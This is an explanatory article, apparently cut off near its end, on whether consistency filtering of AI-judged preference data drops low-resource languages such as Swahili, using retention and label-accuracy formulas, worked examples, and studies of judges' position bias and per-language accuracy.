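# Does consistency filtering of preference data drop low-resource languages?

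## What is consistency filtering, and what would it mean for it to drop a language?

Consistency filtering is a step in preparing the data that developers use to shape how AI language models behave. Much of that data consists of preference pairs, each of which is a prompt with two answers, one labelled better than the other. The label comes from a judge, which may be a person but is now usually another AI model. Judges can be inconsistent. For example, an AI model sometimes changes its choice when it compares the same two answers again or in the opposite order. A consistency filter keeps an item only if repeated or parallel judgments of it agree.

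Such a rule will discard a larger share of Swahili pairs than English pairs if judges are less consistent in Swahili, even though the rule doesn't refer to language. The model will then learn what makes a good answer mostly from English and a few other languages.

### From prompts to a trained model

Developers start with prompts, often ones people have typed into chatbots, and have one or more models write several answers to each. A judge ranks or scores the answers, and the developers pair a good one with a bad one. In *Are You Sure?*, Devine (2024) used this method to build Mitsu, a preference dataset in 62 languages. Seven models answered each prompt, GPT-4 ranked the answers, and the best and worst formed the pair.

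Training on the pairs can take two forms, which Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *CM-Align*, set out side by side. In the older form, developers first train a reward model, a model that gives an answer a numerical score. For each pair, training tries to make this quantity small:

loss = −log σ(score of the better answer − score of the worse answer)

Here σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability. If the reward model scores both answers equally, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the better answer scores 2 points higher, the loss falls to 0.13. The language model then generates new answers, and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting point.

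The newer form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate reward model. It uses the same loss, but scores an answer by how much more probable it has become than it was under the starting model. Each pair therefore directly changes the language model, raising the probability of one answer relative to the other.

Under both methods, a wrong label pushes the model toward the worse answer. Under the formula, this push is strongest where the model already ranked the answers correctly. If the model favours the better answer by 2 points and the label marks the other as better, the loss is 2.13 instead of the 0.13 it would be with a correct label.

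### Why developers discard pairs

Wrong labels are common enough to worry about. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) applied Cleanlab, a tool that flags statistically suspicious labels, to existing preference datasets. It flagged 3.58% of the pairs in HelpSteer and 47.77% of those in SHP, both of which have human labels. A flagged label isn't necessarily wrong, so the difference between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone.

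AI labels also have problems. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) notes that in UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by GPT-4, the two answers in a pair often received identical scores, and agreement with humans was only 59–68%, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers trained an independent reward model and removed the pairs it ranked in the opposite order. With those pairs removed, models from the Llama and Qwen families did better on almost all benchmarks. Developers who filter want this kind of gain, and they are willing to lose some data for higher label accuracy, meaning the share of kept items whose label names the better answer.

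The other reason for filtering is that a model can learn little from some pairs. Devine gives the example of three models that answer the question "What is the capital of France?" If the answers are "Paris", "Lyon" and "Delhi", most people would rank them alike. If all three say Paris in slightly different words, even people would struggle to agree on the best and the worst, and a model trained on the resulting pair would learn a contrast that hardly exists. There is good evidence that judges are less consistent when answers are close in quality. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, collected more than 150,000 judgments from 15 AI judges and found that the effect of answer order depended strongly on the gap in quality between the answers, and only weakly on their length.

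A judge may be inconsistent because the two answers are about equally good or because it is weak in the language. A consistency filter discards the pair in either case. Discarding the three versions of "Paris" does no harm, but discarding a Swahili pair in which any Swahili speaker could see the better answer removes a useful training example.

### The kinds of consistency filter

The simplest check is to show a judge the same two answers in both orders. If it picks whichever answer comes first both times, it has followed position, and the filter drops the pair. Order agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of AI judges, measured consistency this way and found that most judges favoured the first position. How much a swap filter removes depends heavily on the judge.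 On 1,120 answer pairs in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping the answers changed the verdict 25.3% of the time for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76.2% of the time for Llama3-8B-Instruct.

Developers can also apply the check to units smaller than a pair. *CriterAlign* (2026) has the judge compare two answers on several criteria and drops only the criterion verdicts that change when the answers swap positions. Before filtering, position A won 44.4% of criterion verdicts and position B won 31.5%. After filtering, the figures were 40.3% and 42.0%.

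Another check is to have the judge compare the same two answers several times. Over five runs, it might return A, A, B, A, A. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measures this instability as a flip rate, which is one minus the share of the most common verdict, or 0.2 here. A strict filter would drop this pair and a lenient one would keep it. The degree to which a judge's verdicts match across repetitions is called repeat agreement. Devine's filter uses this kind of check. GPT-4 ranked each set of answers five times, and only 8.4% of top answers came top every time. However, the answers appeared in a new random order on each run, so his filter responds to position effects as well as to variation between identical runs.

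A judge can give the same verdict every time it sees a comparison and still be biased by the order of the answers. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat agreement of the judges in the study (0.992) but was also among the most biased by position. A filter that repeats each comparison without changing the answer order would keep nearly all of Qwen's verdicts, including the ones that only reflect which answer came first.

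Developers can also ask several judges to compare the answers and keep only the pairs on which the judges agree. If one AI model prefers answer A and another prefers B, the developers drop the pair. Published rules are usually slightly less strict. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a filter that kept a pair when two AI judges both approved it and all their scores were at least 3. When the judges disagreed about keeping a pair, the filter sent it to a person.

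A fourth kind of filter compares languages. Suppose a judge sees the same question and the same two answers in English, Korean and Persian, and picks the first answer in English and Korean but the second in Persian. Cross-language agreement measures how far verdicts match in such parallel material, and a filter could require a match. Two methods already use a close relative of this idea, though they compare a model's own answers rather than a judge's verdicts:

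- Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, put each multiple-choice question to a model in eight languages. They kept the question if one option won outright and at least two languages chose it, and that option became the preferred answer in every language.
- Zhang and colleagues took a single English answer as the reference. In each other language, the answer closest to the reference became the preferred one and the answer furthest from it the rejected one.

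The consensus rule keeps or drops each question in all eight languages at once, so it cannot reduce the data for just one language. A rule that compared each language separately with English could drop a question in one language and keep it in the others.

Any of these filters can use human annotators instead of an AI judge. If two of three experts prefer answer A and the third prefers B, a filter that requires unanimity drops the pair. For the dataset in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), experts kept only the examples on which they could reach satisfactory agreement. After this filtering, an AI model translated the dataset to produce parallel Arabic and English versions.

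Many pipelines filter on something other than agreement. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a judge scored the candidate answers, and a helpfulness pair was kept only if the top score was above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the lowest. This score cut-off does not test whether the judge would give the same scores again, so any harm it did to a language would have a different cause.

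### Which languages are low-resource?

A low-resource language is, roughly, one with little digital text to train on, though researchers draw the line in different places. *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026) found that papers in computational linguistics had applied the label or a similar one to 1,073 languages, with anywhere from a few hundred to over a billion speakers. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) traces some definitions based instead on political standing, money and people, or a community's say in the technology.

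Two measures of how well-resourced a language is dominate in practice. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes, using counts of labelled datasets in two catalogues and Wikipedia pages as the measure of unlabelled text. Class 0, "The Left-Behinds", contains 2,191 languages with almost no data of either kind, while Class 5, "The Winners", contains seven languages.

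The other measure is a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that supplies much of developers' training text. Common Crawl detects the primary language of its HTML pages and publishes each language's percentage. The detector recognises 160 languages, so the figures leave out the rest. Studies use different cut-offs. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) counts a language as high-resource above 1%, medium from 0.1% to 1%, and low below 0.1%.

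The table shows those bands next to the six classes. The class for Arabic comes from Massoud and Ahmadi's list of top-class languages, and the classes for Hindi and Urdu come from *OpenBibleTTS* (2026), a collection of speech recordings.

| Language | Class from datasets and Wikipedia (0–5) | Band from share of Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5 | high |
| Arabic | 5 | medium |
| Korean | 4 | medium |
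| Hindi | 4 | medium |
| Vietnamese | 4 | high |
| Indonesian | 3 | high |
| Urdu | 3 | low |
| Swahili | 2 | low |

Arabic is two classes above Indonesian on one measure and a band below it on the other. Some of this difference depends on where the cutoff happens to fall. Resck and colleagues split their languages at 1% of a 2026 crawl but put Indonesian, at 1.01%, in the lower group because its share was much closer to Persian's (0.88%) than to Spanish's (4.47%). They also put Arabic and Korean in the lower group. Fu and Liu (2025) call Arabic low-resource in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*

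Swahili is low on both measures, and so are most of the world's languages. But a finding about "low-resource languages" may rest on languages in between, such as Arabic and Korean, and may be weak evidence about Swahili. The names of the languages in a study are therefore a better guide to where its findings apply than the label "low-resource".

### Measuring loss and agreement

The retention rate is the share of a language's items that survive a filter. In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 English pairs and 200 Swahili pairs, a filter that keeps 8,000 of the English pairs and 100 of the Swahili pairs has retention rates of 80% and 50%. Swahili's share of the dataset falls from about 2.0% to 1.2%, though it was already small before filtering. Strictly, a filter "drops" a language when that language's retention rate is at or near zero, but in a weaker and more plausible sense, it does so when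 it keeps a clearly smaller fraction of that language than of English.

Agreement needs more care than retention, because two sets of verdicts can match by luck. Suppose a judge marks 90% of answers correct in English and 90% correct in Telugu, and the two verdicts match on 90% of the items. If it had handed out its verdicts at random in those proportions, they would still have matched on 82% of items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa corrects for this:

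kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa compares two sets of verdicts, and Fleiss' kappa compares more than two. Fu and Liu use Fleiss' kappa, treating each language as a separate rater.

Correcting agreement for chance can reverse a comparison between languages. In *M-GATE* (2026), several AI judges scored texts that had been translated into another language and back. They gave exactly the same score 77% of the time for German and 68% of the time for Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan. But Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, was higher for Dzongkha (0.90) than for German (0.67). This is probably because the German scores bunched together, which makes chance agreement more likely.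 A filter acts on raw matches, so a low kappa in a language does not by itself show how many pairs the filter would remove there.

Neither measure tests whether the judge is right. A judge that always preferred the longer answer in Amharic would be perfectly consistent, so the filter would keep every Amharic pair, even though many of the labels would be wrong.

### Four claims in one worry

The worry that consistency filtering drops low-resource languages joins four claims:

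1. Judges agree less, with themselves or with one another, in low-resource languages.
2. Filters therefore keep a smaller fraction of the items in those languages.
3. A model trained on what is left behaves worse in those languages than it otherwise would.
4. Developers do not report the loss.

Lower agreement and lower retention need separate evidence. Researchers find lower agreement when they run the same judge on comparable material in many languages. Lower agreement does not necessarily lead to lower retention. That depends on the filtering rule, especially whether developers apply a global threshold, which is one cut-off for all languages, or a per-language threshold, set separately for each language. Determining whether a given dataset retains less of a language's data requires counts for each language from before and after filtering.

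Filtering out more of a language's pairs doesn't necessarily harm the model. The lost pairs may have been mostly mislabelled, or the model may apply what it learned from English pairs to Swahili, for example. The clean test for harm is to train two models that differ only in whether their data includes the filtered-out pairs, then compare how they behave in that language.

If filtering drops a language, the loss may go unreported. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers and found 650 that mention AI judges, of which only 33 used them in multilingual or low-resource settings. Human labelling can also hide differences between languages. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) examined a six-language benchmark whose makers sometimes added a third pass after two annotators had labelled a prompt. They did so for 25.1%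 of the Polish prompts and 61.3% of the Hindi ones, and no released description of the benchmark mentioned how they had handled disagreement.

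## How does lower judge agreement turn into less data kept?

The share of pairs that a consistency filter keeps depends on how often the judge is right and how many of its verdicts have to match. To calculate this share with a simple model, suppose one answer in each pair is better and the judge picks it with probability a. The judge sees the pair once in each order, and its errors are independent, so a mistake in one order doesn't change the chance of a mistake in the other.

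The judge can agree with itself in two ways. It can be right both times, with probability a², or wrong both times, with probability (1 − a)². The filter keeps the pair either way:

retention rate = a² + (1 − a)²

If the filter requires k verdicts to match, the same reasoning gives:

retention rate = aᵏ + (1 − a)ᵏ

Only the first term comes from correct verdicts, so the share of kept labels that are right is:

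label accuracy = aᵏ / (aᵏ + (1 − a)ᵏ)

*On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) attributes the general form of the label-accuracy formula to Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied how far to trust a jury's majority. The label-accuracy formula assumes that, before the judge votes, either answer is equally likely to be the better one, which is reasonable because the answers are in random order.

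### A worked example

A hypothetical dataset has 8,000 English pairs and 2,000 Swahili pairs, and the judge is right 90% of the time in English and 70% in Swahili. The table shows what is left as the filter gets stricter.

| Verdicts that must match | English pairs kept | Swahili pairs kept | Swahili share of dataset | English label accuracy | Swahili label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no filter) | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 90% | 70% |
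| 2 | 6,560 (82%) | 1,160 (58%) | 15% | 99% | 84% |
| 3 | 5,840 (73%) | 740 (37%) | 11% | 99.9% | 93% |
| 5 | 4,724 (59%) | 341 (17%) | 7% | almost 100% | 99% |

Requiring a second matching verdict removes 18% of the English pairs and 42% of the Swahili pairs. Each further verdict removes 10–11% of the remaining English pairs and more than 30% of the remaining Swahili pairs, so the difference compounds. A filter that requires only two matching verdicts does limited damage in this model, because even a judge that guesses at random agrees with itself half the time, so the filter keeps at least half of every language's pairs. With five verdicts, that minimum drops to about 6%.

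### Coverage against accuracy

The stricter filter makes the Swahili labels more accurate. Without a filter, 600 of the 2,000 labels are wrong. Requiring two matching verdicts leaves 1,160 pairs, of which 180 are mislabeled, and requiring five leaves 341, of which about 5 are mislabeled. But the five-verdict filter also discards 1,064 of the 1,400 pairs that had the right label.

Whether that trade is good depends on how much a model learns from a few clean pairs compared with many noisy ones, which can't be worked out from the formulas. Devine trained one model on all 2,714 Mitsu prompts and others on the 75%, 50% and 25% with the most consistent rankings. The 50% cut gave the best balance across the six test languages, matching or beating the full dataset in five. However, the six were Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese and Russian, so we can't conclude much about languages where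 the judge is weak.

Devine's rule also differs from a fixed unanimity requirement because it ranks prompts in all languages together and keeps a set fraction. How much of one language is kept therefore depends partly on how consistent the verdicts are in the others. In the worked example, 5,065 pairs, almost exactly half the dataset, get five matching verdicts. Keeping the most consistent half would remove about 83% of the Swahili pairs and 41% of the English ones.

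A developer who looked only at totals would conclude that the filter works, because label accuracy over both languages together rises from 86% with no filter to 97% with two verdicts and 99.9% with five. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) studied a related practice, in which a classifier answers only when it is confident. Average accuracy generally rose, but the accuracy gaps between groups could widen. In this example, the accuracy gap between the languages narrows, but the gap in coverage widens.

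Developers can reduce the tradeoff between keeping data and removing wrong labels by collecting more verdicts without requiring unanimity. Under Condorcet's assumptions, List explains, the reliability of a majority depends only on its margin, the number of votes for minus the number against, so a 4–1 verdict is as reliable as a 3–0 verdict. A filter that accepts a pair when at least four of five verdicts match would keep 92% of the English pairs and 56% of the Swahili pairs, with 94% of the kept Swahili labels correct. That is almost the same Swahili retention as the two-verdict filter, with far fewer wrong labels, but it needs more calls to the judge.

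The choice of rule can matter even more with a panel of judges. In *ZooWork-ShopRanker*, Xue, Liu and Hu (2026) had three AI judges compare 23,000 pairs of shopping results, chosen because a search engine had ranked them next to each other. Each judge saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The researchers kept a pair if at least one judge picked the same product both times and no judge picked the other product both times. This rule kept 45.7% of the pairs. Requiring all three judges to pick the same product both times would have kept 8.0%.

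Most of that difference came from one judge. Qwen3.5-122B committed on 8.5% of the pairs, compared with 43.0% for Gemma-4-31B. A panel that must be unanimous can keep no more pairs than its least decisive judge commits on, so one judge that is weak in Swahili could remove most of the Swahili pairs, however well the others handle the language.

### When the judge follows position

The model so far treats errors as random, but many judges lean toward one position. Suppose a judge is right with probability a + b when the better answer comes first and a − b when it comes second. Then:

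order agreement = a² + (1 − a)² − 2b²

A judge that always picks the first answer has a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. Its order agreement is zero, so the filter drops every pair. A weaker preference for the first answer also reduces the data kept. If the Swahili judge is still right 70% of the time on average, but 95% when the better answer comes first and 45% when it comes second, retention falls from 58% to 46%. However, the share of kept labels that are correct rises from 84% to 94%, because swapping the order removes many verdicts that only reflected position.

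With the same judge, a filter that repeats the comparison without swapping the answers would keep about 71% of the Swahili pairs, and only 78% of the kept labels would be right.

When a judge must choose one of two answers, order agreement below 50% is a sign that position affects its verdicts, because independent errors cannot push agreement that low. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders without the option of a tie. The verdict changed on 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and on 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, whose order agreement was therefore 47%.

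Shi and colleagues found an even wider gap between the two kinds of agreement. On DevBench, a set of software-development tasks where judges could also declare a tie, Claude-3-Haiku gave its most common verdict on 90% of repeats but was consistent on only 23% of pairs when the order of the responses was swapped. They warn that excluding inconsistent verdicts can leave too little data when position bias is common. If a judge has stronger position bias in some languages, filtering will remove more pairs in those languages than the judge's average accuracy would suggest.

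### When verdicts share their errors

Errors can also repeat for reasons unrelated to position. A judge that lacks the relevant knowledge may pick the same fluent but false Swahili answer every time, and the filter then keeps the wrong label.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, used a correction for this. In their model, each item has its own probability that the judge gets it right, and the verdicts are independent only once that probability is fixed. The more it varies between items, the higher the error correlation, ρ. For two verdicts, the model implies:

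retention rate = 1 − 2a(1 − a)(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0, this is the original formula, and with ρ = 1 the filter keeps everything and corrects nothing. When Yang and colleagues sampled the same judge repeatedly on LLMBar, a test with deliberately misleading answers, ρ was 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models. The independence formula's predictions of majority-vote accuracy were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the corrected formula.

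Such correlations change the worked example substantially. With ρ = 0.7 in both languages, requiring five matching verdicts keeps 89% of the English pairs and 74% of the Swahili pairs. Because the filter removes relatively few pairs, the Swahili share falls only from 20% to 17%. But Swahili label accuracy rises only from 70% to 76%, instead of the 99% it would reach with independent verdicts.

Swapping the answers doesn't remove the problem. If a judge is right with probability a and changes its verdict on a fraction f of pairs, each changed verdict contributes one right answer and one wrong one. This gives the label accuracy after an order filter without assuming independence:

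label accuracy = (a − f/2) / (1 − f)

*Reliability without Validity* tested Llama 3.3 70B on JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with objectively correct labels. The model was right on 66% of them, and 25% of its verdicts changed when the order of the answers was swapped. If its errors in the two orders were independent, about 45% would have changed. A filter that drops pairs whose verdict changes would therefore keep about 75% of the pairs, rather than the 55% that independence predicts, but only about 72% of the kept labels would be right, rather than the predicted 80%. These are estimates because the accuracy and the swap rate came from separate runs.

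Using different models as judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and treated the majority of 100 human labels as the correct answer. The models were right about 68% of the time on average. All nine agreed on 32% of the 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those unanimous verdicts were right. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on about 3% of the items, and 99.99% of those verdicts would have been right.

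Stronger judges also have this problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 preference pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. If all the available judges handle a language badly in the same way, their agreement could stay high, and a filter would keep most of the data along with its errors.

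More accurate judges tend to change fewer verdicts when the two responses are swapped. Across the eight judges that Yang and colleagues tested on LLMBar, the correlation between accuracy and the share of verdicts that changed was −0.96. This is a reason to expect consistency filtering to keep less data in languages where judges are less accurate, but how much less depends on how often a judge makes the same error in both orders.

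### Why a noisier judge can keep more data

The worked example also assumes that the Swahili pairs would be as easy to judge as the English ones if the judge were equally good at both languages. But the answers in the Swahili pairs may be closer in quality, which would make them harder to tell apart in any language.

Suppose the judge sees the true gap in quality between two answers plus a random error that follows a bell curve. It picks the worse answer only when the error is large enough, and in the right direction, to outweigh the gap. If "noise" is the standard deviation of the error, then:

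a = Φ(gap / noise)

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean, so a is 0.5 when there is no gap and 0.84 when the gap equals the noise. Researchers have fitted similar models to AI judges. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a judge's score as true quality plus noise. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), a judge's preference depends on the margin between the candidates multiplied by the judge's sensitivity to it, plus a bias toward one candidate.

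Only the ratio of gap to noise affects a, so a wide gap can make up for a noisy judge. In the next table, the judge is 50% noisier in Swahili than in English, and the errors are again independent.

| | Gap | Noise | Judge is right | Kept after 2 matching verdicts | Kept after 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 1.0 | 84% | 73% | 42% |
| Swahili, same gap | 1.0 | 1.5 | 75% | 62% | 23% |
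| Swahili, wider gap | 2.0 | 1.5 | 91% | 83% | 62% |

If the gap is the same in both languages, Swahili loses more data, as feared. If the Swahili gap is twice as wide, the filter keeps a larger share of the Swahili pairs than of the English pairs, even though the judge is worse at Swahili. In that case, starting from 8,000 English and 2,000 Swahili pairs, the Swahili share of the data would rise from 20% to 22% after two matching verdicts and to 27% after five. A stricter filter increases the skew in whichever direction it already runs. At a Swahili gap of 1.5, both languages have the same ratio, so the filter keeps the same share of each.

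The effect remains in real datasets, which contain a mixture of gaps. If the gaps within each language follow a bell curve centred on zero, with the table's gap values as standard deviations, requiring two matching verdicts keeps 67% of the English pairs. It keeps 60% of the Swahili pairs when their gaps have the same spread as the English ones, and 72% when the spread is twice as wide.

The quality gap between answers could plausibly be wider in a low-resource language. Most current models write correct, fluent English, so their answers may differ only in small ways. In Swahili, one model might write well while another makes basic grammatical mistakes, and even a weak judge could tell them apart. But if all the answering models are equally poor at Swahili, the gap could be narrow, and a noisy judge would struggle to identify the better answer.

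Human comparisons give some idea of how much the gap between two answers varies by language. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, translated 20 English instructions into six other languages, collected answers from five models and asked people to compare them. People called the two answers equally truthful in 28.0% of comparisons in Yoruba, a low-resource West African language, and in 98.8% of those in Spanish. This fits the idea that models differ more in languages with less text to learn from.

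Their ratings of overall quality show a less clear pattern. People declared a tie in 2.0% of the Hindi comparisons and 33.5% of the Urdu ones, though Urdu is the lower-resource language. Some of this difference may arise because different people rated different languages and may have used the tie option differently. Still, if the Urdu answers really were closer in quality, a filter would remove more Urdu than Hindi even if the judge read both languages equally well. Resource level alone therefore can't predict which way the filter will skew a dataset, so researchers have to measure the skew.

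## Do AI judges contradict themselves more often in low-resource languages?

Weak AI judges probably contradict themselves more often in low-resource languages, but the direct evidence comes from one small study. The strongest judges contradict themselves so rarely that language may make little difference to what a consistency filter keeps.

Swap and repeat filters compare a judge's verdicts within one language, so the relevant measurements are order agreement and repeat agreement for each language separately. Hardly anyone has published these. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* classed only two of its 33 multilingual papers as testing a judge's internal consistency. In one, Devine reported repeat agreement for the whole dataset but not by language. In the other, Fu and Liu compared verdicts between languages rather than within each one, and found a kappa of about 0.3.

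### A small judge in four languages

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) measured order agreement in English, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili. To get pairs in which the better answer was known without anyone labelling them, KC took good answers from Aya, a multilingual dataset, and paired each with a damaged copy. A program made the copies by cutting off the last sentences, shuffling the sentences, changing the numbers, deleting capitalised words such as names, or padding the answer with repeated sentences.

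Each language had 100 pairs, made from ten answers, five kinds of damage and two levels of severity. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared each pair in both orders. It is a small open model that KC ran in compressed form on an Apple computer. The last column of the table shows the order agreement that the two-vote formula predicts from the judge's accuracy.

| Language | Accuracy | Order agreement, measured | Order agreement, predicted |
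|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.815 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Hindi | 0.835 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Arabic | 0.770 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Swahili | 0.660 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

The formula predicts a gap of 15 points between English and Swahili, and KC measured 15. The measured values are 1 to 7 points lower than the predictions in all four languages. A steady preference for one position is too small to explain this. The largest, in Hindi, changed the original answer's win rate by 9 points, which would lower order agreement by less than half a point. The judge may have leaned toward the first answer on some pairs and the second on others, or the shortfall may be due to chance.

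The accuracies all correspond to whole numbers of correct verdicts out of 200, which suggests that the judge declared few or no ties. If it declared none, an order filter would have dropped more pairs in Swahili than in English. It would have kept 63 English pairs, all labeled correctly, and 48 Swahili pairs, 8 of them labeled incorrectly.

These numbers are uncertain, though. The margin of error on the 15-point gap would be about 14 points even if all 100 pairs in each language were independent. They aren't, because each original answer appears in ten pairs, so one unusual Swahili answer could shift the result noticeably. The languages also had different source answers, and damage may have been harder to spot in the Swahili ones. Deleting capitalised words may have changed very little in Hindi and Arabic, whose scripts have no capital letters. This doesn't affect the comparison between English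 and Swahili, which both use the Latin alphabet.

KC concludes that this model should not judge Swahili without extra safeguards, which seems right. But a compressed 7-billion-parameter model is far weaker than the judges a well-funded developer would use, so the result can't show whether those judges have the same problem.

### Four judges in English and Chinese

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) tested more capable judges on many more items, but not in a low-resource language. Yin used GPT-4.1 Mini to translate all 419 items of LLMBar, the test with deliberately misleading answers, into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English. Yin told the model to preserve every mistake in the answers, since repairing the worse answer would invalidate the label. Four judges then compared each pair in both orders. The table shows how often the verdict changed with the order.

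| Judge | English | Chinese | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 15.0% | 16.7% | 19.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.6% | 15.3% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.3% | 16.0% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.3% | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| Mean | 12.1% | 14.9% | 18.1% |

All four judges were most consistent in English and least consistent on mixed text. But for three of them, English and Chinese differed by only about 2 points, which is within the margin of error for a single judge. An order filter would have kept, on average, 88% of the English pairs and 85% of the Chinese ones.

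GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy fell more than its consistency from English to Chinese. Counting a tie as half right, it was right 78.8% of the time in English and 72.8% in Chinese. If its errors in the two orders had been independent, its verdict would have changed for 33% of pairs in English and 40% in Chinese. The actual shares were 15.0% and 16.7%, because the judge usually made the same mistake in both orders. A consistency filter would therefore have kept nearly the same share of pairs in both languages, but only about 77% of the Chinese labels it kept would have been right, compared with 84% of the English ones.

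Yin also checked whether the judges simply prefer English. Each judge compared the better English answer with its Chinese translation, where the right verdict is a tie. The judges declared a tie in 82–98% of these comparisons, and when they did choose, all four chose the Chinese version more often. Changing an item from English to Chinese or mixed text, with the answers in the same order, still changed the verdict 10.7–14.4% of the time, about as often as swapping their order did in English.

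Judges' instability matters more for a filter than any preference they have for a language. Both answers in an ordinary preference pair are in the same language, so a preference for English would not favor either one.

A model did the translation and no bilingual person checked it, so some verdicts may have changed because the translation altered the answer. An automatic check flagged 19 items with suspicious differences in length or numbers. Without them, switching to Chinese or mixed text still changed 9.1–13.8% of verdicts. The larger limitation is that Chinese is one of the best-resourced languages. If judges are slightly less consistent even in Chinese, they are plausibly much less consistent in Yoruba, but we can't tell from Yin's data.

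### Order agreement across 47 language varieties

The broadest measurement is in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026), which compares three judges: GPT-6.1, the open model Qwen3.8-27B, and Jev, a low-cost model that outputs a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text. The answer pairs came from MENLO, a dataset in which people rated answers in 47 language varieties, including four kinds of English, and Hindi in both its own script and Latin letters. The study used the 5,166 pairs whose answers had different ratings, and each judge compared every pair in both orders.

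Order agreement, averaged over the 47 varieties, was 94.6% for GPT-6.1, 93.2% for Jev and 76.6% for Qwen. The paper doesn't break these averages down by variety, so agreement could differ widely between languages. For example, GPT-6.1's average would be the same if 37 varieties averaged 97% and the other ten averaged 86%. Qwen's could come from 37 varieties averaging 80% and ten averaging 64%.

Still, an order filter could do only limited damage overall, since with GPT-6.1 as the judge it would discard about one pair in twenty. Discarding those pairs would also raise GPT-6.1's agreement with the human ratings only slightly, from 72.0% to about 73%. The two-vote formula would predict order agreement of only 60–62% from the three judges' accuracies. Actual order agreement is much higher because the judges mostly disagree with the human raters in the same way in both orders.

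The paper does break down accuracy by variety, which gives an indirect clue, since less accurate judges tend to change more verdicts. There is no clear fall in low-resource languages:

| Variety | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 56.4% | 58.3% | 60.3% |
| US English | 66.3% | 68.5% | 69.6% |
| Gujarati | 73.0% | 74.3% | 64.3% |
| Marathi | 76.1% | 80.3% | 71.0% |
| Nepali | 73.6% | 73.6% | 75.3% |
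| Swahili | 76.8% | 76.8% | 75.2% |
| Average of all 47 | 74.6% | 74.7% | 72.0% |

Gujarati, Marathi, Nepali and Swahili are the lowest-resource languages in MENLO on the six-class scale based on datasets and Wikipedia. Jev's accuracy averaged 75% on these four, Qwen's 76% and GPT-6.1's 71%, almost the same as over all 47 varieties.

This doesn't mean that the judges are better at Swahili than German, because each variety had its own prompts, answers and human raters. The German pairs may have been closer in quality, or the German raters may have had less predictable tastes. Each variety also had only about 110 pairs on average, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly 8 points. But real preference datasets also contain different pairs in each language, and in this one any weakness the judges had in low-resource languages was too small to show.

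### When every language gets the same questions

In a different test, Liu and colleagues used the same material in every language: 311 multiple-choice questions in 23 languages from the Global-MMLU-Lite dataset. They paired each question with its right answer and with one wrong answer, and the judge decided whether each proposed answer was correct. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of right answers the judge accepted and the share of wrong answers it rejected. Guessing would score 50%.

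| Language | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.6% | 89.9% | 97.3% |
| Albanian | 92.9% | 87.1% | 96.6% |
| Swahili | 83.1% | 76.2% | 95.2% |
| Burmese | 83.8% | 66.4% | 94.9% |
| Yoruba | 74.9% | 68.8% | 93.1% |

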